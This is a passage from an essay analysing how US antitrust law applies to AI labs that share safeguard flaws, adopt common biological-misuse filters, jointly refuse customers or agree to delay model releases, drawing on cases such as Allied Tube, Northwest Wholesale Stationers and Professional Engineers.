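An exchange outside the zone was not automatically illegal. The zones formally covered only health care, but lawyers in other industries also used the numbers because they had little other guidance.

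The Justice Department withdrew its health care antitrust policy statements on February 3, 2023, and the FTC did the same that July. The department considered them "overly permissive on certain subjects, such as information sharing", according to *Justice Department Withdraws Health Care Antitrust Enforcement Policy Statements* by the American Action Forum, a think tank. The Forum objected that the department's recent enforcement cases were a poor substitute for written guidance. In *The DOJ Withdraws Three Outdated Antitrust Enforcement Policy Statements*, the law firm Steptoe expected the department to develop new standards one case at a time. The department filed the Agri Stats case in September 2023.

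Some of the limits in the Agri Stats settlement are looser than those in the safety zones the Justice Department had withdrawn. The settlement allows data that is 45 days old and statistics from three companies, while the safety zones required data more than three months old and statistics from five. But the settlement also bans Agri Stats's sales reports and makes the company offer most of its other data to the public. The department seems to have thought that using older, averaged data was not enough to make an exchange of prices safe.

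The safety zones would have done little for the four labs in the invented case anyway. They required a statistic to draw on data from at least five companies, and a warning about a particular flaw is not a statistic.

### Eight things a lab might share

The table applies the courts' factors to information that could help reduce biological risk. No court has ruled on any of these items for AI labs. Ratings marked "Inference" rest only on the general factors, while the other entries name the closest case. All the ratings assume a private exchange between competing labs.

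| What the lab shares | Likely risk | Reason | Safer form | Basis for the rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A flaw in a safeguard | Low | It helps rivals with repairs and says little about their commercial plans | Leave out the date of the fix and any product that is waiting for it | Inference |
| A test method | Very low | Each lab still runs the test and acts on the results alone | Publish the method, or have an outside body hold the hazardous parts | Inference |
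| Biological test scores of a released model | Low | The model is already on sale, and outsiders can often test it | Publish the scores, or have an outside tester do so | Inference |
| The same scores for an unreleased model | Medium to high | They show how capable a rival's next product will be | Name the ability that rivals should test for, without scores, model or date | Inference |
| A planned release date | High | Rivals can time their own releases around it | Leave it out, or announce it to the public | Close to *Todd*, on future salary budgets |
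| Spending on safeguards | Medium; high if current and itemized | It is a cost, and a lab may spend less if it knows that rivals do | Have an outsider combine old figures from enough companies | Inference, with support from the Agri Stats settlement |
| How often a filter blocks legitimate scientists | Medium | It measures a quality that customers care about | Have an outside tester publish results for released models | Inference |
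| Data on a suspicious account | Low to medium | It can expose deception, but it also identifies a customer | Share the signs of misuse without prices or contract terms | Close to *Cement* (1925), on fraud by customers |

How much a lab reveals by sharing test scores depends on timing. Once a model is on sale, a rival can buy access and run many of the same tests, so sharing the results reveals little. Before release, a rival could use the scores to judge whether to rush out an improved model or wait. A lab can avoid much of this problem by instead telling rivals that models may soon be able to plan a certain kind of laboratory work, and that they should test for it. Rivals will probably guess that the warning is based on the lab's own unreleased model, but they would still learn less than they would from a score and a date.

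Sharing information about how often a filter blocks legitimate scientists is rated as riskier than sharing information about a broken filter, although both concern the same safeguard. The reason is that refusals affect competition, since a vaccine researcher whose questions are constantly refused may move to another company's model. If a lab learns privately that its rivals refuse just as many, it has less reason to spend money on a more precise filter, and the researcher has nowhere better to go. If the figures were published, the researcher could choose the best model, and labs would have more reason to improve their filters. This is one of the few items on the list for which publication serves both safety and competition, provided that the figures do not reveal which requests get through.

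Exchanges of spending figures are harder to judge. A lab that learns its competitors spend far more on biological safeguards might be embarrassed into spending more too, which would be good for safety, but it could just as easily learn that they spend less and cut its own budget. Labs don't need to know each other's spending to fix problems with their safeguards, so it is hard to see why they would take the risk of sharing it.

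The most helpful old precedent for sharing information about suspicious accounts is *Cement Manufacturers Protective Association v. United States* (1925). Cement makers exchanged details of specific construction jobs, which helped them catch contractors who obtained more cement than a job needed so they could get the extra at a lower price. The Supreme Court allowed the exchange. When it condemned the box makers' exchange in *Container*, it distinguished *Cement* because the cement makers had been protecting themselves against fraud.

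A customer who hides the purpose of a biology project by splitting it among several labs is somewhat like those contractors. Labs should not rely too heavily on the comparison, because the wallboard makers in *Gypsum* also said that they were guarding against fraud. A report about an account is safest if it describes what the user did and leaves each recipient to investigate its own records. It does not need to include what the customer pays, which is irrelevant to whether the project is dangerous. Privacy law may restrict these reports even when antitrust law does not.

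### The opening case, worked through

In the opening case, the testers' warning about a broken filter included the date of the fix and a question about holding back the next model, and the lawyers cut both. They might get the rest of the message to the three rivals as follows.

Each notice begins with a statement of purpose, which explains that the notice describes a weakness in a safeguard against biological misuse and that recipients may use it only to test and repair their own safeguards. The statement gives recipients a rule to follow and later gives a judge evidence of the sender's intent. After *Gypsum*, the statement will not protect anything in the notice that the stated purpose does not require.

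Next, the lawyers ask why the testers chose these three rivals. The testers chose them because they know people there, which is a poor reason. The lawyers replace it with a written rule that the notice goes to any developer that uses this type of filter on a model with serious biological abilities and can keep the details secure. Only the same three companies qualify. If a smaller competitor had qualified, it should have received the notice too. Excluding it would leave a dangerous flaw open and might give it grounds to complain that the large labs had shut it out.

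The testers then edit the notice twice. To remove commercial information, they delete the name of the unreleased model on which they first noticed the problem and the number of customers affected. To avoid spreading hazardous information, they replace the biological requests that got past the filter with harmless examples that cause the same failure, so that engineers can reproduce it. With only one of these edits, the notice could still create legal risk or spread hazardous information.

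The lab sends the notice through a neutral intermediary, which could be the Frontier Model Forum or an independent testing organization. The intermediary checks that the flaw is real, removes the sender's name and looks for commercial details that the lawyers missed. It also passes on technical questions in writing, so that engineers avoid calls where someone might ask about launch dates. An organization that the labs do not fund would look more independent than the Forum, though it might be slower or know less about the filters. *Todd* and Agri Stats both involved intermediaries, so using one is not enough by itself. The benefit comes from removing the sender's name and commercial details.

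Each receiving company gives the notice to what antitrust lawyers call a clean team: here, a lawyer and a few named engineers who repair safeguards and have no role in pricing or launch planning. Some labs will be unable to arrange this because the only person who understands the filter also attends launch meetings. The sender should therefore write a notice that would do no commercial harm even if everyone at those meetings read it.

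The sending lab's counsel keeps a record of what the lab sent, when, to whom and why, along with a list of the deletions. Counsel also keeps the original draft, including the question about holding back models. That question may be embarrassing, but the lab never sent it, and destroying the draft would look far worse in a lawsuit. If all three rivals change their filters in the same week, a plaintiff might call that a coordinated restriction of the product, and the lab could use the record to show a simpler explanation.

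Each recipient then decides alone what to do. One repairs its filter in a day, another switches off some biology features while it works on a repair, and the third finds that its filter does not have the flaw. Each writes down its own reasons and does not tell the others its plans. If the testers want to publish their research later, the intermediary can ask each company privately whether it has finished. It tells the testers only when every company has finished, without revealing which was last.

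A plaintiff would find it very hard to show that this exchange harmed competition. The companies learned nothing about one another's prices, output or plans, and customers got safer products. The exchange is very probably lawful, although this is also an inference.

The procedure might take a week the first time, which is a long time to leave a flaw in a filter unfixed. Most of the work does not depend on the particular flaw, so labs that settle the purpose statement, the rule for choosing recipients and the lists of readers in advance could probably send the next notice within hours.

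### The same case with one fact changed

Suppose the facts are the same, except that the recipients are also told that the lab will hold back its next model for six weeks while it repairs the filter.

The sentence is true, and the testers included it only to show how serious the flaw is. But one rival had been rushing to launch before that model and now has six extra weeks. Another had planned a price cut to keep its customers from leaving and now postpones it. By the end of the month, all three have delayed their launches, although none replied to the notice.

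A customer who sues can now make both kinds of claim. A court might infer an agreement to delay from the fact that four competitors delayed their products soon after one of them privately disclosed its plans to the others. Even without such an agreement, the customer could challenge the exchange itself, because it gave rivals specific, current and secret information about a competitor's future output in a market with few sellers. The labs could answer that a single disclosure, with nothing given in return, is not an agreement to exchange information. That answer would be weaker if they had a standing arrangement to send one another notices, because the box makers in *Container* lost over a looser understanding.

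The statement of purpose would not help much, because nobody needs to know the launch date to repair a filter. The intermediary should have deleted the sentence with the date, and it made its own position worse by forwarding that sentence. If the lab wants to explain the delay, it can announce the new date publicly, so that its customers and rivals learn it at the same time.

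## May labs adopt common biological safeguards or turn away the same customers?

In the opening case, the exchange was probably lawful in large part because each lab that received the warning decided alone how to respond. Suppose the testers now propose that all four labs install the same stronger filter and stop serving the same suspicious customers. Antitrust law leaves labs fairly free to write and recommend common safety standards. It is stricter when they bind one another to a standard, and strictest when they agree to turn a customer away.

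### A stricter filter is a different product

A stricter biological filter usually allows fewer dangerous answers but blocks more scientists. Because dangerous requests are rare, most of the requests that even a good filter blocks are legitimate. Suppose a lab receives a million biology requests, of which 100 are dangerous. A filter that catches 95% of the dangerous requests and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest would stop 95 dangerous requests and 9,999 legitimate ones.

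These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how much room labs have to compete on precision. A lab that cut its wrongful blocks to 0.2% would turn away about 8,000 fewer legitimate requests. If all four labs agreed to use the same filter at the same setting, that competition would end. They could avoid much of this problem by agreeing only on a limit on how often a model gives dangerous help. Each lab could then design its own filter and compete to meet that limit with the fewest wrongful blocks.

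A common standard can also help customers. For *Competitive Compliance*, Hovde, Weathers and Franz (2026) interviewed companies that make DNA to order and scientists who buy it. The scientists did not know which sequences a given company would flag, or which documents would clear a flagged order, and the confusion delayed their work. A biologist who uses several AI models may well have the same trouble. Hovde and colleagues want the government to make screening mandatory, so they have a reason to stress this benefit, but benefits of this kind do count under the rule of reason.

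### Who writes the standard, and who enforces it

Courts have long been wary of safety standards that competitors write together. In *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988), the Supreme Court noted that agreeing on a product standard is "implicitly an agreement not to manufacture, distribute, or purchase certain types of products". Most lower courts had nevertheless applied the rule of reason, because a good standard can help competition. The Supreme Court said standards can have this benefit when they are based on objective expert judgment and set through a procedure that keeps members with a commercial stake from biasing the outcome.

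The case concerned the National Electrical Code, which many state and local governments adopt as law. Almost all the tubing that carried wires through buildings was steel, and a manufacturer of plastic tubing wanted the code to approve its product. The largest maker of steel tubing and its allies recruited 230 people to join the association that wrote the code. They spent more than $100,000 to bring these recruits to the annual meeting, where group leaders used walkie-talkies and hand signals to tell them how to vote. The members voted against approving plastic tubing, 394 to 390.

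A jury found the steel company liable for $3.8 million before trebling, even though it also found that the company had broken none of the association's rules and had acted at least partly from a genuine belief that plastic was unsafe. That belief had some scientific basis, since burning plastic tubing might give off toxic fumes. The Supreme Court decided only that the company had no immunity, which left the verdict in place. A lab that sincerely fears bioweapons could likewise be liable for helping to rig a standard against a rival.

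Direct lobbying, however, is immune from antitrust liability. The steel companies could lawfully have jointly asked governments to ban plastic tubing. Labs could likewise ask Congress together to require minimum biological safeguards, even if a smaller competitor would struggle to meet them.

Companies can also abuse the interpretation of a standard, as in *American Society of Mechanical Engineers, Inc. v. Hydrolevel Corp* (1982). Hydrolevel sold a device that cuts off a boiler's fuel when the water runs low, and in 1971 it won an important customer from the market leader. One of the leader's vice presidents was also vice chairman of the subcommittee that interpreted the engineering society's code for such devices. He and the subcommittee's chairman drafted a question to the society about devices like Hydrolevel's. The chairman then wrote the society's answer, which in effect declared the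 devices unsafe, and the leader's sales staff used it to discourage customers from buying them. Hydrolevel eventually sold all its assets, except the lawsuit, for salvage value.

The Court held the society liable, although it was a non-profit, because its reputation gave weight to its officials' actions. The Court noted that the case did not involve a good-faith interpretation reasonably supported by health or safety concerns. The Frontier Model Forum could face similar liability if an employee of one member, acting in the Forum's name, privately told customers that a rival's filter fell short of a Forum standard.

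The legal risk grows when competitors enforce a standard. In *Radiant Burners, Inc. v. Peoples Gas Light & Coke Co.* (1961), a trade association tested gas burners and gave a seal of approval to those that passed. A manufacturer whose burner did not get the seal complained that its rivals influenced the tests and that gas companies in the association refused to supply gas for burners without the seal. The Supreme Court ruled on the complaint alone, before any of these claims had been proved, and held that such a joint refusal would be illegal regardless of the burner's merits or how small its maker was.

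Amazon, Google and Microsoft all belong to the Forum and rent computing power to other companies. If the Forum awarded a seal for biological safeguards and those three refused to rent to developers without it, the facts would be uncomfortably close to those in *Radiant Burners*, with computing power in place of gas.

Together, these decisions suggest a procedure, though none prescribes it in full. Outside biologists and smaller developers should have meaningful influence over the standard, and no lab's employee should rule on a competitor's product. Developers should be able to appeal rulings to someone independent, and each should remain free to ignore the standard.

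The requirements and the reasons for them should be public, and Felstead also has open technical standards in mind. An outside body could withhold the hazardous test prompts and publish everything else, but someone would have to check its decisions, since the harm to Hydrolevel began with a private ruling. The Forum is poorly suited to write anything stronger than a recommendation because its board represents six companies with a commercial interest in the result.

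### A test, a threshold and a minimum

The least risky option for the four labs is to publish a recommended test, such as a set of questions with scoring instructions, that any developer could use or ignore. *Progress And Prospects For a Nucleic Acid Screening Test Set* describes a similar effort in the DNA industry, where a working group of companies built a prototype set of test sequences to measure how accurately screening works.

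The labs could also agree on a risk threshold, such as treating a model as high-risk once it outscores human experts on the test. As with the threshold in the Forum's 2025 paper, the legal risk depends on whether they also agree, even informally, on what to do when a model crosses it.

An agreement not to sell any model below a given level of protection is much riskier under antitrust law. Suppose the labs agree that every model they sell must refuse at least 90% of high-risk biological prompts. By SecureBio's count, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66%, so the agreement would have kept it off the market until OpenAI improved it. The labs would argue that the minimum protects customers' trust in AI and removes the temptation to win business with a weak filter. A plaintiff would answer that customers who wanted a stricter model could already buy one, and that the agreement took a choice away from everyone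 else. The Court in *Allied Tube* quoted a treatise that lists lost choice and the end of competition on quality among the possible harms of standardization.

It is unclear which test a court would apply to an agreement on minimum safeguards. The labs would call it a safety standard, which courts usually judge under the rule of reason, while the plaintiff would call it an output restriction, which is usually illegal per se. The labs would have a stronger case if an independent body had set the minimum and each lab were free to leave the agreement. But a lab could then leave whenever it wanted to sell a model with weaker safeguards. To prevent that, the other labs would need some way to punish it, and joint punishment could amount to a group boycott.

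### When a joint refusal is a group boycott

The Supreme Court set out the modern approach in *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery & Printing* (1985). About 100 office-supply retailers bought goods through a cooperative, which in 1978 expelled one of them, Pacific, without giving it a reason or a hearing. Pacific could still buy from the cooperative at the price members paid, but it lost its annual share of the profits, about $10,000 that year. An appeals court held the expulsion illegal per se because the cooperative had offered no hearing, and the Supreme Court reversed.

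The Court explained that its per se boycott cases had generally involved companies trying to harm a competitor by cutting it off from suppliers or customers. The boycotters often controlled something the target needed to compete, and frequently dominated the market. They generally had no plausible argument that the refusal made the market more efficient. A boycott can be illegal per se without all of these features. But a retailer expelled from a buying cooperative must at least show that the cooperative has market power or controls something essential, and Pacific had shown neither.

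The Court also held that the legality of a boycott or refusal does not depend on whether there was a hearing. This is in slight tension with *Allied Tube*, which emphasized procedure. The most likely way to reconcile the two is to treat a fair procedure as evidence that a refusal has a real safety purpose. Courts look for pretexts, and the *Northwest* opinion noted that an expulsion with little connection to the cooperative's legitimate purposes might suggest a wish to harm a rival.

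A plaintiff could probably show that the leading labs together have market power. The outcome would then depend largely on whom the labs had turned away and how good their reason was. S. 5105, a Senate bill introduced in July 2026 to exempt some cooperation between labs, has a clause on boycotts that would be relevant to the cases below.

#### A shared list of suspect accounts

Most people on a list of accounts suspected of biological misuse would be customers who do not compete with the labs, so the list would lack the usual purpose of a per se boycott, which is to disadvantage competitors. As with a single report about an account, each lab should investigate for itself. Promising to ban everyone on the list carries more legal risk than deciding independently. It is also bad practice, because one lab's mistake would shut a legitimate scientist out of every leading model at once. Entries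 should expire, and the people listed should be able to challenge them. *Northwest* does not require these safeguards, but they would reduce mistakes and help the labs under the rule of reason.

The platform that Anthropic banned in 2026 supplied Claude to life scientists, so it was both a customer and something of a competitor. A joint ban on it would therefore look more like the boycotts that courts have condemned. The labs would have a strong answer, though, because the platform existed partly to get around their restrictions.

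#### A common rule on who is a trusted researcher

Labs that offer their best biological capabilities only to trusted users have to decide who qualifies. If they all agree to require a post at a recognized institution and approval from a biosafety committee, every lab might turn away a two-person startup that one of them might otherwise have accepted after a closer look. Some of the excluded companies could be rivals. Google's parent company, Alphabet, also owns Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery business that might benefit if small drug-discovery startups lost access to the best models.

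The labs could instead pay an outside body to verify facts such as a researcher's identity, employer and biosafety approvals. Each lab would then decide separately what to let the researcher do. Hovde and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for DNA orders, in which the government would give screening companies a list of institutions registered to work with dangerous pathogens and toxins, so that researchers at those institutions could skip repeated checks. A shared list of people who have passed a check is easier to defend than a shared list of people to refuse, provided that each lab may also admit people who are not on the list.

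#### A joint refusal to connect to DNA companies that do not screen

An AI agent that plans an experiment could also order the DNA for it if the lab connects the agent to a company that makes DNA. Labs might agree to connect their models only to companies that screen orders for dangerous sequences. The labs do not compete with DNA companies, but companies that screen would gain business from those that do not. A plaintiff would have a much better case if the screening companies had asked the labs for this rule.

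A DNA company can probably still operate without a connection to an AI model, so the labs do not control anything it needs. That could change if agents began placing most orders. The labs would also have an unusually good justification, since their refusal addresses a specific danger and a company could end it by adopting one of several free screening tools. Even so, each lab can get most of the benefit by adopting the rule alone, and it has its own interest in keeping its agent from ordering something dangerous.

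Large buyers already make such choices. California's two public university systems keep a list of DNA suppliers that meet the industry's screening criteria, according to the Center for Health Security's *Key Policies*. They keep it under guidance that followed a state law, so they face less antitrust risk than labs acting on a private agreement.

### The gene-synthesis consortium

The criteria on California's list come from the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, the closest working precedent for competitors adopting a common biological safeguard. In 2006 a Guardian reporter had part of a dangerous virus's DNA delivered to a London apartment. Three years later, five major DNA companies formed the consortium and agreed on a screening protocol. The consortium had 23 members by 2022, according to *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022) by EBRC, a research consortium for engineering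 biology.

Bionity reported in 2009 that the protocol requires each member to check the complete sequence of every synthetic-gene order against the consortium's own database of regulated pathogens and wider reference databases. Members also commit to screen customers, keep records, refuse problem orders and report suspicious ones. The protocol goes well beyond a recommended test, because members agree not to fill certain orders. A company must show that it can screen before it joins, but EBRC found no requirement for later retesting.

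The International Gene Synthesis Consortium said its founders had about 80% of world capacity (*World's Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol*). The Institute for Progress, a think tank, also puts the membership at roughly 80% of the industry (*Preventing the Misuse of DNA Synthesis*). Hovde and colleagues say only that the members have a majority of capacity, and cite an expert estimate that 20% of synthetic DNA orders still go unscreened. As of January 2026, no general US law required screening, but researchers with federal funding had to buy from companies that screen.

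No court appears to have ruled on whether the consortium complies with antitrust law, and the Justice Department does not appear to have published an opinion on it. Seventeen years without a known challenge is mildly reassuring, but perhaps nobody lost enough to sue. A customer refused by a member could always try a company outside the consortium. This gap makes the protocol less effective but probably also legally safer, because members cannot shut anyone out of the market. A joint refusal by AI labs would have a similar gap wherever a customer could turn to an open-weight model.

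The founders also took sensible precautions by first consulting the FBI and the Departments of Homeland Security and State for more than three years, and by inviting any company with significant business in gene synthesis to join. Consulting officials does not confer immunity, but it would help show that the companies had a real safety purpose. The government did not write the protocol. The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology's *Gene Synthesis Screening* (2024) noted that the consortium's rules differed from federal guidance and that both were voluntary.

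DNA screening is an imperfect precedent for AI labs. Screening does not change the DNA that an approved customer receives, whereas a stricter filter can make a model less useful to every biologist. The costs for smaller competitors may also differ. About four companies control much of the bulk DNA market, and dozens of smaller ones serve specialized customers. Hovde and colleagues argue that a screening mandate would be unlikely to protect the large companies from new rivals, because free tools exist and screening is a small part of specialized producers' costs. Smaller AI developers may find a good biological filter much harder to build. The large labs could reduce that problem, and strengthen their legal position, by giving smaller developers a working filter for free.

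### The objection to Project Glasswing

In 2026 Anthropic withheld a model called Claude Mythos from the public because it could find and exploit software flaws. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave access to more than 40 companies, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the security firm CrowdStrike, so they could repair important software. A lab could offer a powerful biological model in the same way.

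Madhavi Singh argues in ProMarket that Anthropic's Glasswing program may be an illegal group boycott. Google can secure its browser before smaller competitors get the same help, and CrowdStrike gains an advantage over security firms outside the program. It is unclear how Anthropic chose the members, and OpenAI and Meta are absent. Singh also worries that companies may exaggerate danger to justify restricting a product, citing OpenAI's warning about releasing GPT-2, which never caused the large-scale harm people had feared. Singh recommends that the companies ask the Justice Department to review the arrangement.

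This argument is weakest in its claim that the members agreed to exclude others. A company that acts alone may generally choose its own customers. If Anthropic selected the members and each only accepted access, they made no agreement with one another to keep anyone out. Singh treats the joint action as clear but offers no evidence that members had a say in who else could join. The companies' exchange of security practices is easier to challenge because they did agree to that. A biology program run by several labs together would also be easier to challenge, since the labs would jointly decide whom to exclude.

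Nobody seems to have answered Singh directly, but others have defended such programs. Abbott (2026), in *Joint Public Inquiry on Potential Additional Guidance Regarding Collaboration Among Competitors*, argues that joint work on AI safety standards and testing ordinarily helps competition. Abbott, a former general counsel of the FTC, notes that Congress has already extended rule-of-reason treatment to standards bodies, and wants the agencies to promise not to challenge most such work. Like the International Center for Law & Economics, Abbott worries most that legal uncertainty prevents useful projects.

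However, Abbott would not protect labs that use safety as a pretext for exclusion or set access rules without a technical or investment-based justification. Abbott and Singh are closer on this point than they first appear, because both would want to know why some companies got access and others did not. A lab with a closed biology program could prepare by writing down its criteria before it chooses anyone, then admitting every applicant who meets them.

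## Can the danger of a catastrophe justify an agreement to delay a model?

Anthropic decided by itself to withhold Claude Mythos from the public. Suppose instead that two labs find that their next models both give serious biological uplift, and their chief executives agree to hold both back for three months while engineers strengthen the filters. A US court would probably find that agreement illegal, even if the labs proved that the danger was real. The labs have some better arguments than the danger itself, but each has a serious weakness.

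### Why a joint delay resembles an output restriction

If two developers agree to delay their models for three months, customers cannot buy two products that would otherwise have been on sale during that time. Felstead (2026) warns in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a court could see such a pause as an output restriction and condemn it per se.

The agreement also removes competitive pressure between the labs. A lab that delays alone may lose customers to its rival, but if both delay, neither has to choose between caution and market share. Removing this pressure would make the agreement useful for safety, but it is also the kind of harm that antitrust law exists to prevent.

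A lab's lawyers would worry about the size of the damages. Suppose, for example, that the two labs have 10 million subscribers between them, and a jury accepts that the new models would have been worth an extra $5 a month to each subscriber. A three-month delay would then cost subscribers $150 million. Antitrust damages are trebled, so the plaintiffs could collect $450 million, and they could collect all of it from either lab. The $5 would be hard to prove, because nobody can observe what customers would have paid for a product that was not on sale.

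The labs compete largely by improving their models, so a delay could reduce competition even if, as they could argue, they are not selling less of anything because their existing models remain available. Three months is a long time in this market. Felstead cites an estimate by METR, which evaluates AI models, that the length of software tasks AI can complete doubles roughly every four months. At that rate, a model three months newer could handle tasks about 1.7 times as long.

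### The engineers' safety defense

The leading case on safety as a defense is *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The Society's code of ethics prohibited competitive bidding. A client had to choose an engineer by background and reputation before the two could discuss the fee. If the client insisted on comparing prices first, the engineer was supposed to withdraw.

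The Justice Department sued in 1972. The Society answered that bidding was dangerous because a safe and economical design takes a lot of testing and calculation, and an engineer who had won a job with a low bid would be tempted to skimp on both. It also pointed out that Congress had told federal agencies to choose engineers in much the same way as the Society's code required.

The trial judge rejected this defense without deciding whether bidding had ever led to unsafe work, and the Supreme Court held that the judge did not need to decide it. Under the rule of reason, a court asks only whether an agreement promotes or suppresses competition. By the Society's own argument, the ban on bidding suppressed competition, because it could protect the public only by keeping fees higher than they would have been with bidding. The argument amounted to a claim that competition itself was harmful, which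 the Court called "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act".

In the Court's view, Congress had already decided that competition generally improves products, including their safety, because buyers can choose among sellers. There might be exceptions, but judges could not inquire into them. Badly made cars, drugs, food and aircraft parts can all kill people, so an exception for dangerous products would exempt much of what the law covers. An industry that believes it needs an exemption has to ask Congress.

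The two labs would have the same problem as the engineers. Their delay protects the public by keeping them from racing each other, so they would be arguing that competition leads to unsafe products.

The labs could try to distinguish their case from *Professional Engineers* by pointing out who would be hurt. The Court assumed that buyers care about safety, but most victims of a biological attack would not be the lab's customers, and a customer planning an attack would prefer a weaker filter. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient because the risks are catastrophic and fall mostly on outsiders. The argument seems right as economics, but it only partly distinguishes the labs from the engineers, since a badly designed bridge also endangers people who never hired the engineer. The main difference is the size of the possible disaster, and after that decision a court might refuse to hear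 evidence about it.

The Society also claimed that its rule affected only the timing of competition, since clients could still bargain over the fee after choosing an engineer. The Court replied that bargaining with one seller is no substitute for competition among several. The labs have a stronger argument because their models would compete fully after three months. However, the Court added that the effect on competition matters in any case, and customers would still have lost three months of competition.

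#### Which benefits still count

Safety can still be relevant under *Professional Engineers*. The Court said that ethical rules might promote competition, and it left the Society free to propose a narrower rule against deceptively low bids. It also discussed a 1711 English case in which the seller of a bakery promised not to compete nearby for a time. That promise made the business worth buying, and this benefit outweighed a small, temporary loss of competition.

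The labs may get the most help from a footnote in which the Court observed that judges had upheld safety-related marketing restrictions if they had no anticompetitive effect and were reasonably ancillary to protecting the public, or to protecting the seller from product liability. But the labs would struggle to show that a joint delay of two leading models had no anticompetitive effect. The example in the footnote was also quite different, since it involved one manufacturer's limits on a distributor of hair products.

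Justices Blackmun and Rehnquist wanted to leave open whether a profession could ever rely on benefits other than increased competition. Even so, they found the engineers' rule far too broad, because it stopped a client from consulting several engineers at once even after giving each full details of the project. A court sympathetic to the labs might also find a delay too broad if it covered entire models when only a few biology features were dangerous.

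Some lawyers oppose giving courts more flexibility. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), one antitrust expert argued that *Professional Engineers* may prohibit judges from weighing safety against competition at all. The expert feared that a safety exception would lead companies to defend other restraints by citing whatever social goals were popular. The fear is reasonable, but a statute limited to catastrophic risk would largely avoid this problem.

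### Dentists' x-rays and college athletes

Two later Supreme Court decisions make it harder to treat the engineers' case as an oddity. In *F.T.C. v. Indiana Federation of Dentists* (1986), a group of dentists had agreed not to send patients' x-rays to insurers, who wanted to use them to check whether proposed treatments were necessary. The dentists said that insurers relying on x-rays alone might refuse to pay for care that patients needed.

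The Court declined to apply the per se rule but ruled unanimously against the dentists. Their agreement had actually kept insurers from getting something they wanted, so the FTC did not need a detailed study of the market. The Court also rejected the dentists' safety argument, which assumed that customers would make dangerous choices if given the information they asked for. Persuading a judge to apply the rule of reason would therefore help the two labs, but they could still lose quickly if customers had plainly wanted the delayed models.

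*NCAA v. Alston* (2021) concerned limits on the education-related benefits that colleges could offer their athletes, such as graduate scholarships and paid internships. The NCAA, which regulates college sports, argued that it deserved special treatment because it served important social purposes. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected this argument and told the NCAA to take it to Congress.

The courts in *Alston* were less hostile to arguments about what customers want. The NCAA argued that fans valued college sports partly because the players were amateurs, and the trial judge accepted this enough to leave some limits on pay in place. The Supreme Court noted that companies do not have to use the least restrictive means of achieving a legitimate benefit. If the labs can show that customers value a safety measure, that benefit might count, but they would still have to explain why the measure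 required an agreement.

### The best arguments for a joint delay

#### The delay is part of joint safety work

The labs could argue that the delay is ancillary to a joint investigation of their filters. If a court agreed, it would apply the rule of reason. But engineers can usually investigate a filter together without the labs promising to keep both models off the market, which weakens the argument.

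A narrower promise than a fixed three-month delay would be easier to defend. Suppose both filters have the same flaw, and releasing either model would let attackers discover it before the other lab had a fix. The labs might agree to hold back their models until the fix is ready, for two weeks at most. That promise protects the joint work, whereas the fixed delay looks more like an agreement not to compete.

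Joint research between rivals can lead to an antitrust suit, as it did for US carmakers in 1969. General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association had worked together on pollution-control devices since the 1950s and had agreed to share patents in the field without charging royalties. In *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Association*, the Justice Department alleged that they had also agreed not to compete in developing and installing the devices.

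The department claimed that in 1961 the companies agreed to wait until the 1963 model year to fit cars sold outside California with a device that controlled crankcase fumes. They could have fitted it a year earlier, and some had been willing to. In 1964, the department said, they agreed to try to delay exhaust controls in California until the 1967 model year. State regulators then required the controls for 1966 models, and the companies supplied them.

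The carmakers settled later in 1969 without a trial or an admission of wrongdoing, so no court decided whether they had made these agreements. The settlement barred them from conspiring to delay pollution controls and limited their exchanges of confidential information about the technology.

The government's theory was that the carmakers had removed the risk of a rival getting ahead, and two labs that agreed to delay a model would be doing the same. The labs would point out that they were delaying a danger, while the carmakers had allegedly delayed a safeguard. That difference matters a great deal to the public, but the labs would still have removed the risk of a rival getting ahead. Labs working together on biological filters would come close to repeating the alleged offense if they agreed that nobody would install a better filter until everyone could. Such an agreement would also make an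 attack more likely.

#### The delay protects the product or the market

The labs could instead argue that customers value a model they can trust. But each lab can delay its own model to make it safer, and if enough customers choose that lab because they care about safety, it doesn't need an agreement.

The labs might answer that customers cannot judge biological safety, so a careless lab loses no business. The U.S. Supreme Court's *California Dental Association v. FTC* (1999) gives this argument some support. A dental association had restricted its members' advertising of discounts and quality. The Court found it plausible that the restrictions protected patients from misleading claims, and held that judges could not condemn them after only a brief look. The labs could use the decision to ask for a fuller hearing, but they could still lose. Their agreement would delay the product itself,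 while the dentists had restricted only advertising, and labs could inform their customers by publishing independent safety tests.

Labs could argue more ambitiously that the delay protects the whole market. An attack traced to one model might lead governments to ban similar models or customers to abandon them, so a careless lab could ruin careful ones. This is probably the labs' best economic argument, because no single lab bears all the losses its carelessness causes. The argument's legal weakness is that a court would have to accept a definite loss of competition now to avoid a possible one later. Sports leagues can show that their product needs some agreements between rivals, but labs already sell models without agreeing when to release them. A judge might also see this as the engineers' argument that competition is dangerous, with the danger now to the market instead of the public.

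#### The model could not lawfully be sold

If a law prohibited selling a model until it had adequate safeguards, two labs that agreed to hold back such models would not seem to restrain any lawful competition. But no general US law appears to prohibit selling a model just because it provides biological uplift. The labs would have to rely on a less specific rule, such as product liability, and could easily be wrong about how it applied.

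The dentists in Indiana argued similarly that insurers' use of x-rays amounted to practicing dentistry without a license. The Court replied that the unlawfulness of a practice does not by itself justify a conspiracy among competitors to prevent it, since enforcing the law is the government's job.

The government can also act directly. In June 2026 it took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days, according to *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026). A lab that obeys a binding order has made no agreement with its rivals. An official's encouragement protects labs much less, because official approval does not by itself give immunity to companies that agree to restrain trade.

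### Could labs design a lawful pause?

Felstead considers a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer stops work on it and on similar models. Other developers then receive a warning and pause their own similar models. They all resume only after meeting set safety thresholds. The antitrust risk depends on what the developers commit to.

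| Version | What the labs commit to | Antitrust risk | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pause | Nothing; each decides alone, under public pressure | Low | A rival can carry on |
| Pausing agreement | A contract to test models, report failures and pause | High; possibly illegal per se | The contract proves that they agreed |
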